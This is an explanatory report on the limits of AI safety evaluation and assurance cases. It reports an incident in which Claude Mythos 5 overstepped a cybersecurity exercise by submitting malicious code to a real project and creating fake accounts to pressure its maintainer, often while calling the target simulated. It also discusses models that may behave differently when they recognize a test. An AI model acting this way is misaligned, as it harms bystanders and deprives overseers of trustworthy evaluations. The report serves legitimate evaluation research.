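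An evaluation that finds no problems supports only a narrow conclusion. In April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) reported no confirmed instances of four frontier models sabotaging AI safety research in tests. The result was reassuring about those models on that task, but it could not show how another model would behave in a cybersecurity exercise three months later.

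### How far one correct answer predicts the next

The gap between a good average and dependable behaviour is measurable even on easy questions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people can answer without expertise, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and within each family the task stays the same while details such as names or layout change.

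The Google researchers put every question to 18 models six times. On a single try, the best five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. The researchers then calculated how often a model would be right every time if they drew four of its six answers to each question in a family, for 16 answers in total. The same five models averaged 86 percent on this measure.

The stricter score falls quickly because one wrong answer can sharply lower the score for a whole family of questions. Suppose a model answers three of a family's four questions correctly on all six tries and the fourth correctly on five. Only five of the 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to that fourth question leave out the wrong one, so the family scores one third. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries but by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

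If each answer independently had a 96.9 percent chance of being right, the average accuracy of the top five models, a model would get all 16 right only about 60 percent of the time. The models did better because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Asking the same question 3,000 times therefore doesn't provide the 3,000 independent trials needed to bound a rare failure.

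The comparison within families is more discouraging for evaluators who want to extrapolate, because a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the others in the family. One family tested spatial reasoning with four versions of a question, which the researchers had checked required the same reasoning. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same version, giving 78 wrong answers to it in total, compared with 11 for the other three versions combined.

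Human judgement is a poor guide to where AI models are weak. People did worst on mathematical and verbal questions and best on visual ones, while the models did the reverse. A grid planner can reasonably start with the faults closest to large generators, but an AI evaluator who starts with the questions that seem hardest may not be testing the models where they are weakest.

These scores don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. The exam therefore resembles a hand-picked list of severe faults. People who tried the original question in each family, without tools, were right 91 percent of the time, which is below the best models' score on a single try. But one model may answer millions of people, so a weakness in it affects all of them.

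### Replaying the July 2026 incident

The exam tests whether a model can do what people ask, but AISI had to investigate a model that did something nobody had asked for. In July 2026, AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, which was its usual practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

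In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no harm resulted. The model had described its targets as simulated, so investigators wanted to know whether it had made an honest mistake.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) answered this with replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. During a long task, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The AISI team took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the outside world's responses, so that nothing could reach the internet. In separate runs, they stopped the model and asked it about the maintainer.

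After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often carried out an attack that they described as harmful when asked.

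This is a serious problem for any evaluation that relies on asking the model questions, the first method in the EU code's list of examples. Mythos 5 could have passed a written test on whether attacking bystanders is acceptable. Its explanations were also unreliable. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI program because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the team found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have permitted the attack.

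In the replays, AISI could rerun the actual AI model and change only what it had been told, so it could find out which information affected the attack. This was an important advantage over the studies of the 1996 blackout, in which two different grid models fitted the same recording.

### When a model recognizes the test

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises in which a model could be tempted to attack an outsider, to learn whether the behaviour was an isolated case. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, as a share of runs, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it held back.

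| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
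| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two scores of zero have different explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly didn't attack because the attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might carry it out. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, which sounds much better, but it may also have detected the test.

A test can overstate the danger if the model concludes that its surroundings are simulated, because it may then do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of its runs that the responses it received were fabricated, so its 32 percent result is hard to interpret. A test can also understate the danger, since a model may behave better than usual if it concludes that its behaviour is being checked.

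In only 2 percent of its runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its behaviour was being tested. Anthropic's later models raised it much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognizing tests. A clean score is consistent with both explanations, and more runs of the same test would not distinguish them.

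Grid engineers don't face this problem in the same form, because a generator cannot infer why a short circuit happened and change its response. The closest parallel is a solar plant whose software behaves differently from the model its manufacturer supplied, but planners can detect that by comparing the model with recordings of real disturbances. AI developers can make a similar comparison by monitoring AI models in use, as the EU code requires, but this finds the problem only after release.

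Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic, and AISI is working on this. They can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it recognizes the test, as AISI did. That reasoning was essential to AISI's investigation, but it came from the model under test, and the team could not independently verify it. The EU code tells developers to minimize deception by the model during evaluation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

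Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against disregarding bad behaviour whenever a model says that its surroundings are fake. In the original incident, Mythos 5 said the same about real people, so such a claim is no evidence that a model would behave well outside a test.

### Combining tests, proofs and argument

If a developer has a proof about some of its software, imperfect tests and a monitoring plan, it needs a way to judge what they establish together. Engineers in other industries use an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a safety claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence.

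Suppose a company wants an AI agent to repair faults in its software. The top claim in its assurance case is that the agent will not damage customers' records, and this might rest on three smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt to resolve |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot change the records directly | A formal proof about the access controls | Does the proof cover every route to the records? |
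| The agent does not write code that would damage them | 299 randomly chosen repair tasks without a harmful change | Did the agent recognize the tasks as tests? |
| The tasks resemble its real work | A comparison with the company's repair records | Will its work change? |

Bloomfield and Rushby want each step in such an argument to be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. The example fails this standard because, even if nothing is wrong with the tests, 299 clean trials are consistent with a harmful change in up to 1 percent of tasks, so they can't establish that the agent will never make one. The company has to weaken the top claim or add another safeguard, such as a program that checks each change before it takes effect.

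A defeater is a recorded doubt about an assurance case. The people responsible for the case must either refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file so that later reviewers can see how they were refuted. This is useful for AI because a list of test scores leaves out doubts such as whether the model recognized that it was being tested.

They also ask how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind, and whether it would fit the opposite claim equally well. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that a safe model has a 95 percent chance of a clean result. If an unsafe model has only a 5 percent chance of one, a clean result raises the probability that the model is safe from 50 to 95 percent. If unsafe models often recognize the test and so have a 60 percent chance of a clean result, the probability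 rises only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61 percent

The evaluator has the same clean result in both cases, but it is worth far less in the second.

### Warnings from critical-systems engineering

An assurance case can also make a weak argument look thorough. Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards, because people who want to launch a product tend to look for evidence in its favour. They propose writing cases that argue for the opposite conclusion.

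They doubt that AI developers have strong enough evidence to put into a case. Aircraft software gets much of its assurance from engineers' understanding of how it works, and nobody has that understanding of a large neural network. They think the usual methods, such as random tests and simulated attacks, give "very low confidence" because testers have to treat the model as a black box. They also don't expect developers to reach the reliability of critical systems by extending their current methods, since engineers usually have to design and justify a system differently when it needs to be thousands of times more reliable.

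For this reason they recommend guards, which are simple, well-verified programs that check what a complicated system is about to do. A guard works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, as with an energy test on a proposed generation schedule. The AI frameworks they had examined by 2024 relied on adjusting the model instead, which in their view resembles "the fox guarding the henhouse". They made an exception for guaranteed safe AI, but noted that it covered only three of the eight steps in their account of safety engineering. It left out hazard analysis and the check that the safety requirements address the hazards, two of the steps where they think failures are most likely.

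The EU code has since met part of this criticism by requiring developers to identify risks systematically and describe how each might lead to harm. But it applies to AI models, not the products companies build with them, although developers must consider foreseeable uses. Bloomfield and Rushby consider safety a property of a whole system in its surroundings. The US aviation regulator, for example, approves software only as part of a particular aircraft. A contingency study likewise covers one grid in a stated condition, whereas an AI developer may release one model for use in thousands of products that the developer has never seen.

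Models also change often, so a case that took months to write may describe a version no longer in use. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes storing each claim in a machine-readable form and tying it to a digital fingerprint of the exact model tested. If a developer changes the model, the fingerprint no longer matches, and software can block the release until there is new evidence. Zhao has demonstrated this with a prototype.

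Such a system still depends on sound rules for combining evidence. In one of Zhao's examples, one model withstands 80 percent of attacks and another 60 percent, and the rule assigns the lower figure to a system in which the two vote. That figure can be too high, because a system that needs both models to be right could withstand as few as 40 percent of attacks if the two fail on different ones.
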